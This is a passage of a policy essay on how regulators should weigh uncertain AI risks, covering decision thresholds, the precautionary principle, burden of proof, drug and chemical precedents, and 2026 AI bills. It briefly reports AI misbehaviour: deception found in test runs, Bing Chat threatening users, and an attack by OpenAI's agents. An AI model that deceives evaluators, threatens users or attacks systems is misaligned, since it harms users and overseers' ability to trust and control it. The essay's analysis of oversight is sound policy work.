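Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, rejected Rudner's first premise. He thought scientists should report how probable a hypothesis is and let others decide how to act on it. Suppose a laboratory tests a batch of polio vaccine for live virus. A physician wants to give the vaccine to a child, and a veterinarian wants to give it to a pet monkey. The probability that the batch is clean might be high enough for the monkey but too low for the child. If the laboratory accepts or rejects the batch without reporting that probability, it will serve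 one of them badly.

Rudner had anticipated this objection. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that this probability is correct, and so has still made a value judgment. Jeffrey answered that scientists needn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he considered Rudner's argument one of the most serious difficulties for his view.

Douglas's rat example raises a more practical problem. The probability the official receives already reflects the pathologists' decisions about borderline slides, and she can't undo them. Reporting also involves choices. Steele (2012), in *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments*, concludes that science advisers can't avoid value judgments, even though critics were right to fault Rudner's original argument. One of her examples, which Ohnesorge (2020) describes in *The Limits of Conventional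 Justification*, is the UN climate panel's confidence scale. The scale is coarse, so an adviser whose opinion falls between two levels has to round up or down, and the better direction depends on which mistake would be worse.

The philosopher Gregor Betz suggested that scientists hedge their claims until no reasonable person could doubt them. But a sufficiently hedged report is useless. *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values* (Hicks, Magnus and Wright, 2019) argues that no formal method can settle such trade-offs.

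Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025), in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?*, accept that scientists can always be wrong, but deny that this is a reason to bring social values into judging evidence. They argue that doing so would encourage wishful thinking, and that disagreements about values are harder to resolve than disagreements about evidence.

An official can follow most of Jeffrey's advice and still deal with borderline cases. Suppose an evaluator finds 12 clear cases of deception in 1,000 test runs, and 30 doubtful ones. A report that gives the rate as 1.2%, or 4.2% if all the doubtful cases count, leaves the official to judge whether the risk is acceptable. If the report instead calls the risk "acceptable", someone at the company has already decided how much danger to tolerate.

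### When a choice about errors becomes bias

If scientists may weigh the consequences of error, a company can defend a slanted study as a value judgment. Torsten Wilholt addressed this problem in *Bias and values in scientific research* (2009). One of his cases, as Ohnesorge recounts, is bisphenol A, an ingredient of plastics that is toxic because it resembles the hormone estrogen. Many government-funded studies found that it caused cancer. Industry-funded studies kept using a strain of rat known to be insensitive to estrogen and found no harm. The companies could have defended this choice by saying that they cared more than other people about avoiding false alarms over a useful product.

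Wilholt answers that scientists need shared conventions about error so that they can rely on each other's results without checking every choice. Many conventions would work, just as drivers can use either side of the road as long as they all use the same one. He defines bias as breaking such a convention to make a preferred result more likely. The industry's choice of rats was biased in this sense, whatever the companies thought about the value of plastic.

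Ohnesorge objects that a convention can be bad, and that companies may benefit from keeping it. Under Wilholt's definition, a company that follows a bad convention isn't biased. Ohnesorge would therefore treat conventions as provisional and revise them as evidence comes in. Conventions can also leave much unsettled. Leist, Buettner and colleagues (2024) report that regulators have proposed five safety limits for bisphenol A since 2006, and that these differ by a factor of 250,000.

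AI research has few settled conventions that a company could break. For example, ARC Prize and OpenAI couldn't agree on how much a model should remember during a test. An official can still ask whether a company chose its method before it saw the results, and whether it uses the same method when it expects unfavorable results.

### The threshold for action

Once she has a probability, the official needs a rule for using it. Suppose that restricting a safe model costs K, that failing to restrict a dangerous one costs L, and that a correct decision costs nothing. If the probability of danger is p, the expected cost of acting is (1 − p)K and the expected cost of not acting is pL. Acting is better when:

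pL > (1 − p)K, which means p > K / (K + L)

If a missed danger is nine times as bad as a false alarm, K is 1 and L is 9, so the threshold is 10%.

In the earlier example, a warning raised the official's estimate from 5% to 7.3% if the source gained by warning, and to 17.4% if the source lost by it. At 7.3%, acting has an expected cost of 0.93 and not acting 0.66, so she should leave the model alone. At 17.4%, acting has an expected cost of 0.83 and not acting 1.57, so she should restrict it. This holds even if the two sources used exactly the same words. If she ignored the first source's interest and gave its warning as much weight as the second's, she would restrict a model that she should have left alone.

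Even when restricting a model is the right decision, it will usually turn out to have been unnecessary. Of every 100 models with a 17.4% chance of being dangerous, about 83 are safe. Those 83 won't show that the rule was wrong, although critics can cite them afterward.

### Arguing over the costs

The same rule can be written as:

odds of danger before the warning × likelihood ratio × (L / K) > 1

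Doubling L therefore has the same effect as doubling the likelihood ratio. An interested party who can't make a warning more credible can try to make the disaster sound worse instead, and an opponent can try to make the restriction sound more burdensome.

| K | L | Threshold | Decision at 7.3% | Decision at 17.4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 10% | Don't act | Act |
| 1 | 13 | 7.1% | Act | Act |
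| 2 | 9 | 18.2% | Don't act | Don't act |

Much of the 2026 dispute is about K, the cost of acting needlessly, and L, the cost of acting too late. Amodei's hundreds of billions of dollars in damage from a botnet is an estimate of L, while Johnson's worry about losing the lead to China and Sacks's worry about startups are claims about K. None of these claims comes from an experiment, so the official should discount them for the speaker's interest, just as she discounts claims about probability.

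If L is human extinction, the threshold is close to zero. This explains why the skeptic saw no reason to respond differently to a 1% and a 25% chance of most of humanity dying. Both chances are above the threshold if L is more than 99 times K. Jeffrey found the same reasoning in Plato, where Socrates defends searching for knowledge even if the search will probably fail. If knowledge is worth 1,000 times the effort, a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding it is enough to justify the search.

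Anyone can make a weak claim seem urgent by naming a bigger disaster. An official should ask for evidence that the harm would be as large as the speaker says, and a separate probability for the worst case. A model with a 17.4% chance of doing some serious damage may have a far smaller chance of killing everyone. The official should also check whether the proposed restriction has a small chance of causing a disaster, for instance by giving a less careful developer the lead.

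### A drug regulator with 25 thresholds

Medicine has better data on K and L. The FDA usually tolerates a 2.5% chance that an ineffective drug will pass its trial, whatever the disease. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated that, to do patients the least harm, the figure should be between 23.9% and 27.8% for pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and has no good treatment, and between 1.2% and 1.5% for prostate cancer.

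In their 2015 version, Montazerhodjat and Lo rate the harm from a useless drug's side effects at 0.07 per patient, on a scale where death is 1. Rejecting a good drug leaves patients with the disease, which they rate at 0.71 for pancreatic cancer and 0.05 for prostate cancer. By the threshold formula, a regulator should approve a pancreatic cancer drug if its chance of working is above 9%, and a prostate cancer drug if its chance is above 58%.

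The model also includes the harm from waiting. Each extra patient in a trial delays a good drug for everyone, so the best trial is smaller when the disease is severe.

| Disease | Severity | Best chance of passing a useless drug | Patients in each half of the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Ischemic heart disease | 0.12 | 3.3% | 2,028 |
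| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% | 2,387 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

Montazerhodjat and Lo assume that half of all drugs entering these trials work and that every drug has the same side effects. The first assumption greatly affects their result. If only one pancreatic cancer drug in ten worked, their formulas would give a best figure of about 4%, not far from the FDA's 2.5%. Looser rules would help drug companies, and at least one of the two researchers disclosed a relevant financial relationship, but anyone can rerun the calculation with different assumptions.

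The economist Alex Tabarrok praised the paper in *A Deadly Caution* (2015), a commentary published by FEE, a free-market advocacy group. The subtitle's description of the FDA as "far too conservative" fits 20 of the 25 diseases in the paper's 2015 version. But the FDA's rule is too lax for the other five, which include diabetes and chronic lung disease and account for about three-quarters of the cases. Tabarrok had long criticized the FDA for excessive caution, and he emphasized the part of the result that supported his view.

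An AI regulator can copy the practice of openly stating K, L and the starting probability, and setting different thresholds for a model that writes advertisements and one that designs viruses. She can't reuse the numbers, because nobody has comparable data on the harm AI models do.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats the decision as final, with two options and one shared bill. Real decisions differ in ways that can change the answer.

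Some mistakes are irreversible. Rudner wondered how sure the scientists of the Manhattan Project had been that the first atomic explosion wouldn't start an unstoppable chain reaction. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that an irreversible choice has an extra disadvantage, because we can't change it when we learn more. A developer can't recall open weights after releasing them. A government can usually lift a restriction, but the restriction can still do permanent harm, for instance if a patient dies while a useful system is on hold.

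Waiting for information can be better than deciding now. Suppose a test catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. Testing first cuts the expected loss from 0.83 to 0.40 after the stronger warning, and from 0.66 to 0.22 after the weaker one. The reduction is about 0.43 in both cases, so the official should wait if the expected loss from waiting is smaller than that. That loss is part of K if the model is held back during testing, or a risk of part of L if it stays on sale.

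Governments can also take intermediate measures, such as limiting a model to vetted customers. Suppose this causes a loss of 0.2 if the model is safe and prevents two-thirds of the harm if it is dangerous. It is then the best option whenever the probability of danger is between about 3% and 21%. Both 7.3% and 17.4% fall in that range, so the official would make the same choice at either estimate and no longer has to decide how far to discount the alarmist's warning.

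K and L also fall on different people. A developer that would bear all of K but only a third of L has a threshold of 25%, so it could honestly consider both warnings too weak to act on. Officials have their own incentives. Tabarrok argues that the FDA is too cautious because newspapers write about people who die from a bad drug, while those who die waiting for a good one lie in an "invisible graveyard". If an agency felt all of L but only a quarter of K, it would act at 2.7%. An agency that depended on the industry's goodwill might instead act too late.

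### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle, which comes from environmental policy, offers a rule for the many people who would rather not put numbers on a catastrophe. In its weak form, it holds that uncertainty is no excuse for doing nothing. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, applies this to cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. The threshold formula already implies the weak form, since a probability far below 100% is enough to justify acting when L is large. The weak form is hard to reject, but it doesn't specify how much evidence an official needs before acting.

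The strong form holds that if an activity might cause serious harm, nobody should do it until they have shown it is safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that this forbids every option, because restrictions carry risks too. A country that rejects nuclear power may burn more coal, which also kills people. Similarly, releasing a model that finds security flaws could help criminals break into hospitals, and withholding it could leave hospitals unable to find the flaws first. Sunstein thinks the strong form seems to give advice only because people notice some risks and overlook others. In the formula, the strong form makes both K and L infinite, so K / (K + L) is undefined.

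One reply is to limit the strong form to special cases. In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed that we should avoid the worst outcome when we have no reliable probabilities, would gain little we care about by taking the risk, and could end up with a disaster we couldn't accept. Jeffrey had called a similar rule generally too cautious, because it treats nature as an enemy, but he allowed that it might sometimes be wise and regretted that nobody had explained when. Gardiner's conditions are an attempt to explain this. A permanent ban on advanced AI probably fails them, because people could lose cures and wealth they care about a great deal. A short delay before releasing one model comes closer to meeting them, since it gives up much less. Sunstein himself accepts a narrower principle for catastrophes.

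The philosopher Daniel Steel replied in 2015 that the precautionary principle should not recommend a precaution that it would also forbid, and that a threat should need some scientific support before it counts. If the evidence that a pause would cause a disaster is as good as the evidence that AI would, the principle doesn't support a pause. This answers Sunstein's charge that the principle forbids everything, but it leaves open how much support is enough. An advocate who predicts that AI will escape human control would have to show how that could happen, and so would an executive who predicts that a three-month delay will hand the future to China.

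## Burden of proof and who must show what

Developers and skeptics often say that anyone who wants to restrict AI must first prove it dangerous, and advocates say that companies must first prove it safe. Each side puts the burden of proof on the other. People use the phrase for four separate questions, and a law can answer each of them differently:

- Who has to produce evidence? A party with this duty loses by default if it brings nothing.
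- Who loses if the evidence doesn't settle the matter? This is the burden of proof in the strict sense.
- How strong must the evidence be? This is the standard of proof. American civil courts usually ask whether a claim is more likely true than not, and criminal courts ask for proof beyond a reasonable doubt.
- What happens in the meantime? A model can stay on sale during the dispute, stay off the market, or go only to selected users.

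Suppose that 50 of 1,000 new models are dangerous, and that a good set of tests gives a clean, unclear or alarming result. The dangerous models get 5 clean results, 15 unclear and 30 alarming. The 950 safe ones get 665 clean, 266 unclear and 19 alarming. A regulator allows the clean models and blocks the alarming ones, so the burden of proof decides only the 281 unclear cases. If nobody has to run the tests, every case is unclear, and the burden of proof decides all 1,000.

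| Rule | Dangerous models released | Safe models blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No tests, government loses unclear cases | 50 | 0 |
| No tests, developer loses unclear cases | 0 | 950 |
| Tests, government loses unclear cases | 20 | 19 |
| Tests, developer loses unclear cases | 5 | 285 |

Without tests, the regulator has only two bad policies to choose from. With tests, moving the burden of proof from the government to the developer stops 15 more dangerous models but also blocks 266 more safe ones. That is worth doing only if releasing a dangerous model is at least 18 times as bad as blocking a safe one. Requiring the tests would leave far fewer unclear cases, though most of the public argument is about who should lose them.

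### How the rule changes behavior

The table treats the 1,000 models as fixed, but companies decide what to build partly based on the rules. In *Burden of Proof*, the Harvard law professor Kaplow (2012) examines how strong evidence should have to be when the standard of proof affects how people behave. A low standard deters harmful conduct because wrongdoers expect to lose in court. It also "chills" harmless conduct because innocent people fear losing too.

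Suppose the penalty for a dangerous release is $100 million. One company could earn $60 million by releasing a model carelessly, and another could earn $20 million by releasing one with proper safeguards. Under a low standard of proof, courts penalize 80% of careless releases and 30% of careful ones. The expected penalties are $80 million and $30 million, so neither company goes ahead. Under a high standard, courts penalize 40% of careless releases and 5% of careful ones. The expected penalties fall to $40 million and $5 million, so both companies go ahead.

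The better standard depends on how much harm the careless release does, how much good the careful one does, and how many companies of each kind would change their plans. A court can't determine any of these by asking whether the company before it is more than 50% likely to be guilty. Kaplow suspects that the 50% rule appeals to lawyers mainly because the only other obvious numbers are 0% and 100%. In *Optimal Proof Burdens, Deterrence, and the Chilling of Desirable Behavior*, Kaplow (2011) finds that the best rule differs greatly from the 50% rule when chilling is considered as well as deterrence.

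He also warns that a stricter standard can increase the number of innocent people who lose. If courts penalize 30% of careful releases, perhaps only 100 companies will make one, and 30 of them will be penalized unfairly. If courts penalize 5%, perhaps 800 companies will go ahead, and 40 will be penalized unfairly. The stricter standard is still much better for careful companies, though it would look worse in a news report that counted injustices.

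Blocking a future release differs from punishing a past one, and Kaplow thinks it is fairly close to a medical decision. A sensible doctor deciding whether to operate weighs how much surgery would help a sick patient against how much it would harm a healthy one, rather than asking only whether the patient is more than 50% likely to be ill. The official weighs benefits and harms in the same way when setting the threshold for action. High stakes alone don't justify demanding stronger proof, since they can make both kinds of mistake worse.

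The burden of proof also affects how each side behaves. A side that wins unclear cases has a reason to keep them unclear, so a developer that can sell a model until someone proves it dangerous gains little by looking for danger. During a dispute, the developer benefits from delay if the model stays on sale, while the agency has little reason to hurry if the model is kept off the market.

### What drug and chemical regulators chose

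American drug law puts nearly the whole burden of proof on the manufacturer. In 1937 a company's antibacterial drug, dissolved in a poisonous solvent, killed about 100 people, and the next year Congress required manufacturers to show that new drugs were safe. But if the FDA didn't object within 60 days, a drug could usually go on sale. When a company applied to sell the sedative thalidomide in 1960, the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey kept finding the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. Thalidomide caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children worldwide, but very few in the United States. In 1962 Congress ended automatic approval and required companies to prove that their drugs were effective as well as safe.

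This system delays useful products. In January 2013 the European Union approved Bexsero, a vaccine against a strain of meningitis that American vaccines didn't cover. That year the strain broke out at Princeton University and at the University of California, Santa Barbara, where one student lost both feet. The FDA let Princeton import the vaccine in December as an experimental product, but did not license it until January 2015, two years after Europe. The agency wasn't responsible for all of the delay, because the maker, Novartis, applied for a license only in 2014. An earlier license also might not have protected that student, since even Britain didn't vaccinate routinely until 2015.

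The United States made the opposite choice for chemicals already in use. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let about 62,000 of them stay on the market. To restrict one, the Environmental Protection Agency had to show an unreasonable risk and pick the least burdensome remedy. Before it could make a manufacturer test a chemical, the agency usually had to show that the chemical might be dangerous, which is hard to do without tests.

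After ten years of work, the EPA banned most uses of asbestos in 1989. It estimated that the ban would save 148 to 202 lives and cost $450 million to $800 million. A federal appeals court threw out most of the ban in 1991 because the law required the "least burdensome" adequate measure and the agency hadn't properly considered milder ones. The judges had a point about some products, since banning asbestos pipe would have cost at least $43 million for each life saved. But the agency proposed no other ban of this kind for the next 25 years. Congress dropped the "least burdensome" requirement in 2016, and in 2024 the EPA banned the one type of asbestos that companies still imported.

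The harm is clearer in the case of PFOA, a chemical that DuPont used to make Teflon in West Virginia. By 1984 the company's own tests had found it in local tap water. The EPA had the burden of proof, but DuPont held the evidence. The law required companies to report signs of substantial risk, and in 2005 DuPont paid $16.5 million to settle the EPA's charges that it had withheld information for years. Scientists who studied about 69,000 people exposed to the water later found probable links to six conditions, including kidney and testicular cancer.

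Since 2007 the European Union has followed the rule "no data, no market" for chemicals. A company that makes or imports at least a ton of a chemical each year must register it and supply safety data. Companies therefore have to produce the evidence, but they bear only part of the burden of proof. To restrict a registered chemical, the authorities usually have to show that its risk is unacceptable. A company has to justify continued use only if the substance is on a list of especially worrying ones.

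A company can meet a duty to file data with bad data if nobody checks. Companies have spent billions of euros preparing files on more than 20,000 substances under the European rule, but many of the files are poor. In 2018 German authorities reported that about a third of the files they had checked for the highest-volume chemicals fell short of the legal requirements.

### The case for evidence before rules

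The dispute over California's SB 1047 in 2024 was partly about which of these approaches AI should follow. The bill applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, and take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

Several opponents objected that nobody had observed such harm. Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that there was "little scientific evidence" of it, and in his veto he asked for practices "rooted in science and fact". Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, opposed new kinds of regulation until people understood AI's marginal risk. Rishi Bommasani and sixteen other researchers argued that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt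 "highly committal" policies. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects these statements and argues against them.

The opponents' best argument, which doesn't depend on AI being safe, is that anyone who writes a rule for a danger nobody has seen must guess what it will look like, and a bad guess is hard to undo once companies have organized themselves around it. Newsom complained that SB 1047 selected models by cost and size, although a small specialized model might be just as dangerous, and feared that the bill would give people a false sense of security. Even Amodei, who wanted the government to do more, concedes in his June 2026 essay that it was hard to design the right policies because nobody knew what shape AI's effects would take.

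We can also learn more about AI by waiting than we can about most hazards. A cancer caused by a chemical may take 30 years to appear, while a new generation of AI models arrives within months. And if an imagined harm is enough to justify a rule, legislators have no way to choose among the endless harms people can imagine.

All this assumes that the first serious harm will be small enough to learn from. So far that has been true, since the attack by OpenAI's agents did little damage and Congress learned a lot from it. Advocates reject this assumption. The attack also makes one of the guesses behind SB 1047 look good, because the bill would have required developers, before they began training a model, to have the ability to shut it down.

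### Tobacco, fossil fuels and rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues reply that the evidence legislators are waiting for will not emerge on its own. In 2023 Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat threatened some users, and Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Companies may have reason not to write such things down. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning that an engineer's email about a possible design fault could later help somebody sue. A clean record can also mislead, as it did with the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it exploded on the tenth.

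Casper and colleagues also point out that industries have used the demand for evidence to delay regulation. In 1965, a year after the Surgeon General reported that smoking causes lung cancer, a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990, the physicist Fred Singer wrote that climate science was "too uncertain to justify drastic action". Casper and colleagues print both statements beside a passage from the Lofgren letter and invite readers to guess which one is about AI. Congress required a warning on cigarette packs in 1965, but the FDA could not regulate cigarettes until 2009.

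The resemblance is real, but tobacco companies demanded more evidence when strong evidence already existed, whereas in 2024 the evidence that AI could cause mass casualties was thin. Casper and colleagues also picked cases in which the danger turned out to be real. A counterexample is the sweetener saccharin, which the FDA proposed to ban in 1977 because it gave rats bladder cancer. The industry objected, and Congress kept saccharin on sale with a warning label while scientists studied it further. They found that the rats' cancers came from a process that doesn't apply to people, and Congress dropped the label in 2000. An industry that wants to keep selling its product will ask for more evidence whether or not the product is dangerous, so an official can learn almost nothing about the danger from the request.

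The constructive half of their argument is stronger. They distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they do it. Banning a food ingredient is a substantive rule, while requiring nutrition labels is a process rule. Ignorance can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but it is a reason to require labels sooner, because labels provide the missing information. They propose 15 process rules, including registering frontier models, assessing their risks, commissioning outside assessments, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15 and the United States one.

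They describe the cost of registration as practically negligible. That is fair for registration but less so for the whole list, since outside assessments and regular reports need expensive staff. They also answer the worry that these rules would lead to stricter ones. If that happens, they write, it will be because the information persuaded policymakers, and a democracy shouldn't protect itself from information. This argument is right but incomplete, because officials can misread a frightening report as easily as a reassuring one.

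Both sides have interests. Casper and colleagues point out that five of the seventeen researchers had ties to companies, including Meta and Databricks, that their 2024 article didn't list. Krueger suggested the idea for a 2023 public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

By mid-2025 the two camps' positions were close. Bommasani's group, now twenty people, accepted that industries such as tobacco and fossil fuels had used calls for evidence to justify inaction, and wanted policy to help produce evidence faster. They favored requiring large AI companies to disclose their safety practices publicly, monitoring harm after release, and legally protecting outside researchers who test models in good faith. Several of them also disclosed their company ties this time.

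Casper and colleagues would let governments require risk assessments before release, while Bommasani's group suggests giving companies incentives to evaluate their models. Casper and colleagues defend thresholds based on computing power as the only workable option until agencies can evaluate models well, but Bommasani's group warns against relying on them absolutely. Bommasani's group also puts more weight on marginal risk and on defenses that help whether or not AI is the cause, such as controls on sellers of the materials needed for a bioweapon. It also suggests agreeing in advance on what a government will do if particular evidence appears. People who disagree about whether a danger will ever arrive can still agree on such a plan, which would make it harder for an industry to keep asking for more evidence.

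### Requiring companies to prove safety

Many advocates want AI companies to provide not only information but also proof that a model is safe before releasing it, as drug companies do. The usual objection is that nobody can prove a negative.

California's cancer warning law shows what can go wrong when businesses bear the burden of proof. Under Proposition 65, passed in 1986, a business must warn people about exposure to any chemical the state has listed as a cause of cancer, unless the business can show that the exposure poses no significant risk. In 2018 a judge ruled that Starbucks and other companies had failed to show this for acrylamide, which forms when coffee beans are roasted. There was little evidence that coffee causes cancer, and the state exempted coffee from the warning requirement the following year.

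A company can show that a risk is below a stated level. If a model never fails in n independent trials, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that a model misbehaves in fewer than one in a million uses takes about three million runs without a failure. Those runs would cost far less than a drug trial, but they are good evidence only if the tests resemble real use and the model behaves the same way in both.

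Tests with people are slower. The laboratory trial with 153 novices could not rule out that AI more than doubled their chance of success. If AI made no difference and about 6.6% of each group succeeded, a trial would need about 920 people, six times as many, to have an 80% chance of ruling out a doubling. A developer could pay for that, but might have replaced the model by the time the trial ended.

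The level of safety a company must show matters as much as the proof it must provide. Drug companies have to show that a drug's benefits outweigh its risks for certain patients, not that it is harmless. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Obernolte and Trahan, uses a similar test. It defines acceptable mitigation as enough to make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of both. A company can meet that test without proving that its model poses no risk, but somebody has to decide what the benefits of a general-purpose model are worth, and its maker will rate them highly.

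Regulators need enough qualified staff to judge whether a company has met its burden of proof. The FDA was slow in the 1980s partly because it had too few reviewers. In 1992, Congress let it charge drug companies fees to hire more, and typical review times then fell from about two years to about one. If a government made AI companies prove their models were safe without hiring people to evaluate the evidence, it would either delay every model or approve them all without proper review.

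The burden of proof can also favor established companies, which can best afford to meet it. The bill in the House limits this advantage by requiring more of larger developers. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need continuing outside verification. A startup with $100 million in revenue and less than $1 billion in AI spending would have to publish a report on each frontier model it deployed, but would not need an audit.

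Putting the burden on the government can favor established products. The 1976 chemicals law was stricter about new chemicals than old ones, so a manufacturer with a safer substitute could face more scrutiny than the seller of the chemical it would replace. The same could happen with AI if a law covered only future models, since people could keep using older open-weight models that nobody had tested.

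Critics rightly object that drug regulators keep out useful products, and the objection applies more strongly to writing assistants than to drugs, because a useless writing assistant hurts hardly anyone. This is a good reason not to demand proof of safety for every model, but a weaker reason to exempt a model that could help someone make a virus, especially if the developer can sell it to vetted laboratories in the meantime, much as Princeton could import the vaccine.

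### Where the 2026 proposals put the burden

In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) published a framework under which developers of the most capable models would test those models for catastrophic risks, show how they reduced the risks, and answer to an agency with the authority to act. A summary published with Amodei's essay added that Congress should not override state law unless the federal law was at least as strong as the framework.

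In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft put much more of the burden of proof on the government. Officials could block a model only if it posed an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to outside evaluators.

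Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, adds that evaluators could certify themselves and that the department could never set standards for them. He also reports an objection from Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode that the draft requires the court to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public (K in the threshold for action), but not the harm of leaving the model alone (L). Hashim used to run communications for the Centre for Effective Altruism, which is close to many safety advocates, but anyone can check his description against the leaked text. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the draft, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

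The FRONTIER Act sets nearly the same level of harm, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage, so the two texts differ mainly in who has to show it. The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce stop a model first and defend the decision afterward. A provisional order would need only a preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk, and would lapse after at most 45 days. The developer would have ten days to ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supported the order. The Secretary would then have 30 days to decide. If the developer and the Secretary both used all their time, five days would remain to issue a final order before the provisional one lapsed.

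A final order would last 90 days, and renewing it would require a new finding based on the facts at that time. A court could set the order aside only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful, which is much harder for a company to show than that the Secretary was probably wrong. The bill doesn't define "adequate". The hearing officer could be a subordinate of the Secretary, who would be defending the order.

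Anthropic's preference for a judge is therefore not simply a way to escape regulation. Hashim himself describes the draft as the work of a company targeted by a capricious executive branch. But a court needs time to examine the evidence afresh, and the company opposing the case will often hold the evidence of danger. A legislature could let an official impose a short hold and require a judge to decide independently whether to extend it.

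Amodei's November plan would again require more of developers. It proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days between models, which is unusual because nobody has to prove anything for it to begin. If the evidence is unclear, the developer is held back for that period and no longer. A legislator who wants to know which burden Anthropic would accept should still give a draft bill more weight than an essay, because Congress could enact the draft as written.

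In the European Union, developers already have to produce evidence. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and a developer that disagrees has to supply good arguments. Developers of such models must test them, assess and reduce their risks, and report serious incidents, but they don't need permission to release them. The European Commission can demand information, evaluate a model itself and order its withdrawal, but it has to justify doing so.

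The duty to report serious incidents is less definite than it sounds. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that the Act's definition of a serious incident was written for AI systems rather than the models behind them, and that a purely literal reading could defeat the duty's purpose.

| Proposal or law | Who produces evidence | Who must justify a halt | What happens meanwhile |
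|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's October draft | Developer and self-certified evaluators | Government, to a court | Model stays available until a judge acts |
| FRONTIER Act | Developer and, for the largest, licensed evaluators | Government, at its own hearing | Government can stop the model for up to 45 days |
| Amodei's November plan | Developer, outside testers and embedded evaluators | Nobody, for the waiting period | Developer waits 60 to 90 days before using the model to build the next |
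| EU AI Act | Developer | European Commission | Model stays on the market |

The proposals agree most on the duty to produce evidence. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds the same duties recurring in American state bills and foreign rules, including a written safety framework, public disclosure of it, and risk assessment. Congress could impose those duties without first settling who should win unclear cases.

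### A burden that moves with the stakes and the evidence

A law can also split the burden according to how much harm is possible and who holds the evidence. Whoever has evidence would have to produce it. A developer would hand over its test results and incident records, and the government would supply what it knows about likely attackers, in confidence if necessary. An advocacy group that relies on its own experiment would share the data. A company that says a delay would cost it $500 million would show its accounts. Anyone who withheld evidence without a good reason would lose on the point that the evidence concerned.

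Who loses an unclear case would depend on the stakes. For a model that writes advertisements, a missed danger might be twice as bad as a needless restriction. That ratio is far below the 18 in the earlier example, so the government should lose. For a model that could help design a virus, the ratio might be 100 or more, so the developer should lose.

Suppose a developer wants to release a model that is very good at biology, and it has run the required tests and filed the results. To block the release, the agency has to show from those results that the model gives more help with dangerous laboratory work than people can already get elsewhere, including from open-weight models. It doesn't have to prove that the model would cause a disaster.

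If the agency succeeds, the burden moves to the developer, which has to show that its safeguards work. It might hire outside testers to try to get past them. If 3,000 varied attempts all fail, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that fewer than one in a thousand attempts of that kind would succeed. That may be enough for a public release through the company's own website, where it can watch for attackers and fix weaknesses. The same result would not support releasing the weights, because users could then remove the safeguards.

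If the developer can't show this yet, it may sell the model only to vetted laboratories for 90 days while it improves the safeguards. The restriction then ends unless the agency makes a new case for it. The expiry date gives the agency a reason to work quickly, and the developer has a reason to produce better evidence because it earns more from a full release.

The rule has weak points. Developers will try to have their models classed as low-stakes, as chemical companies surely would have done if the EPA had let them choose, so the class should depend on required tests and not on the developer's description of the product. A developer that expects the results to count against it may also test halfheartedly, so the agency needs to specify how hard the testers must try. The ratio of 100 is a value judgment that tests can't settle. Legislators should set it and publish it, because otherwise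 whoever runs the hearing will choose one without saying so.

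## Fitting the standard of proof to what the claimant stands to gain

A law can base the burden of proof on what is at stake for the public without accounting for what the company stands to gain. No test is perfect, so a bad product will sometimes pass by luck. If passing is valuable enough, a company that knows its product is bad will pay for the test anyway.

### Paying for a test you expect to fail

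Economists and statisticians study this problem as principal-agent hypothesis testing. The principal is a regulator who announces what a product must do to pass, and the agent is a company that decides whether to pay for the test. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) gives an invented example in which a drug trial costs $10 million and passes 80% of useful drugs and 5% of useless ones. Each company knows whether its drug is useful, but the regulator doesn't.

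Suppose a drug trial costs $10 million, and a useless drug has a 5% chance of passing while a useful one has an 80% chance. If approval is worth $100 million, the owner of a useless drug can expect to get back only $5 million, so it doesn't apply. If approval is worth $1 billion, the expected return rises to $50 million, so it does. If there are 20 useless drugs for every useful one and all their owners apply, 56% of the drugs the regulator approves will be useless, even though the trial is as accurate as before.

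In general, if a worthless product passes with probability α, approval earns R and the test costs C, then:

expected profit from bluffing = αR − C

Bluffing doesn't pay as long as α is no higher than C / R. For a trial that costs $50 million, the limits are:

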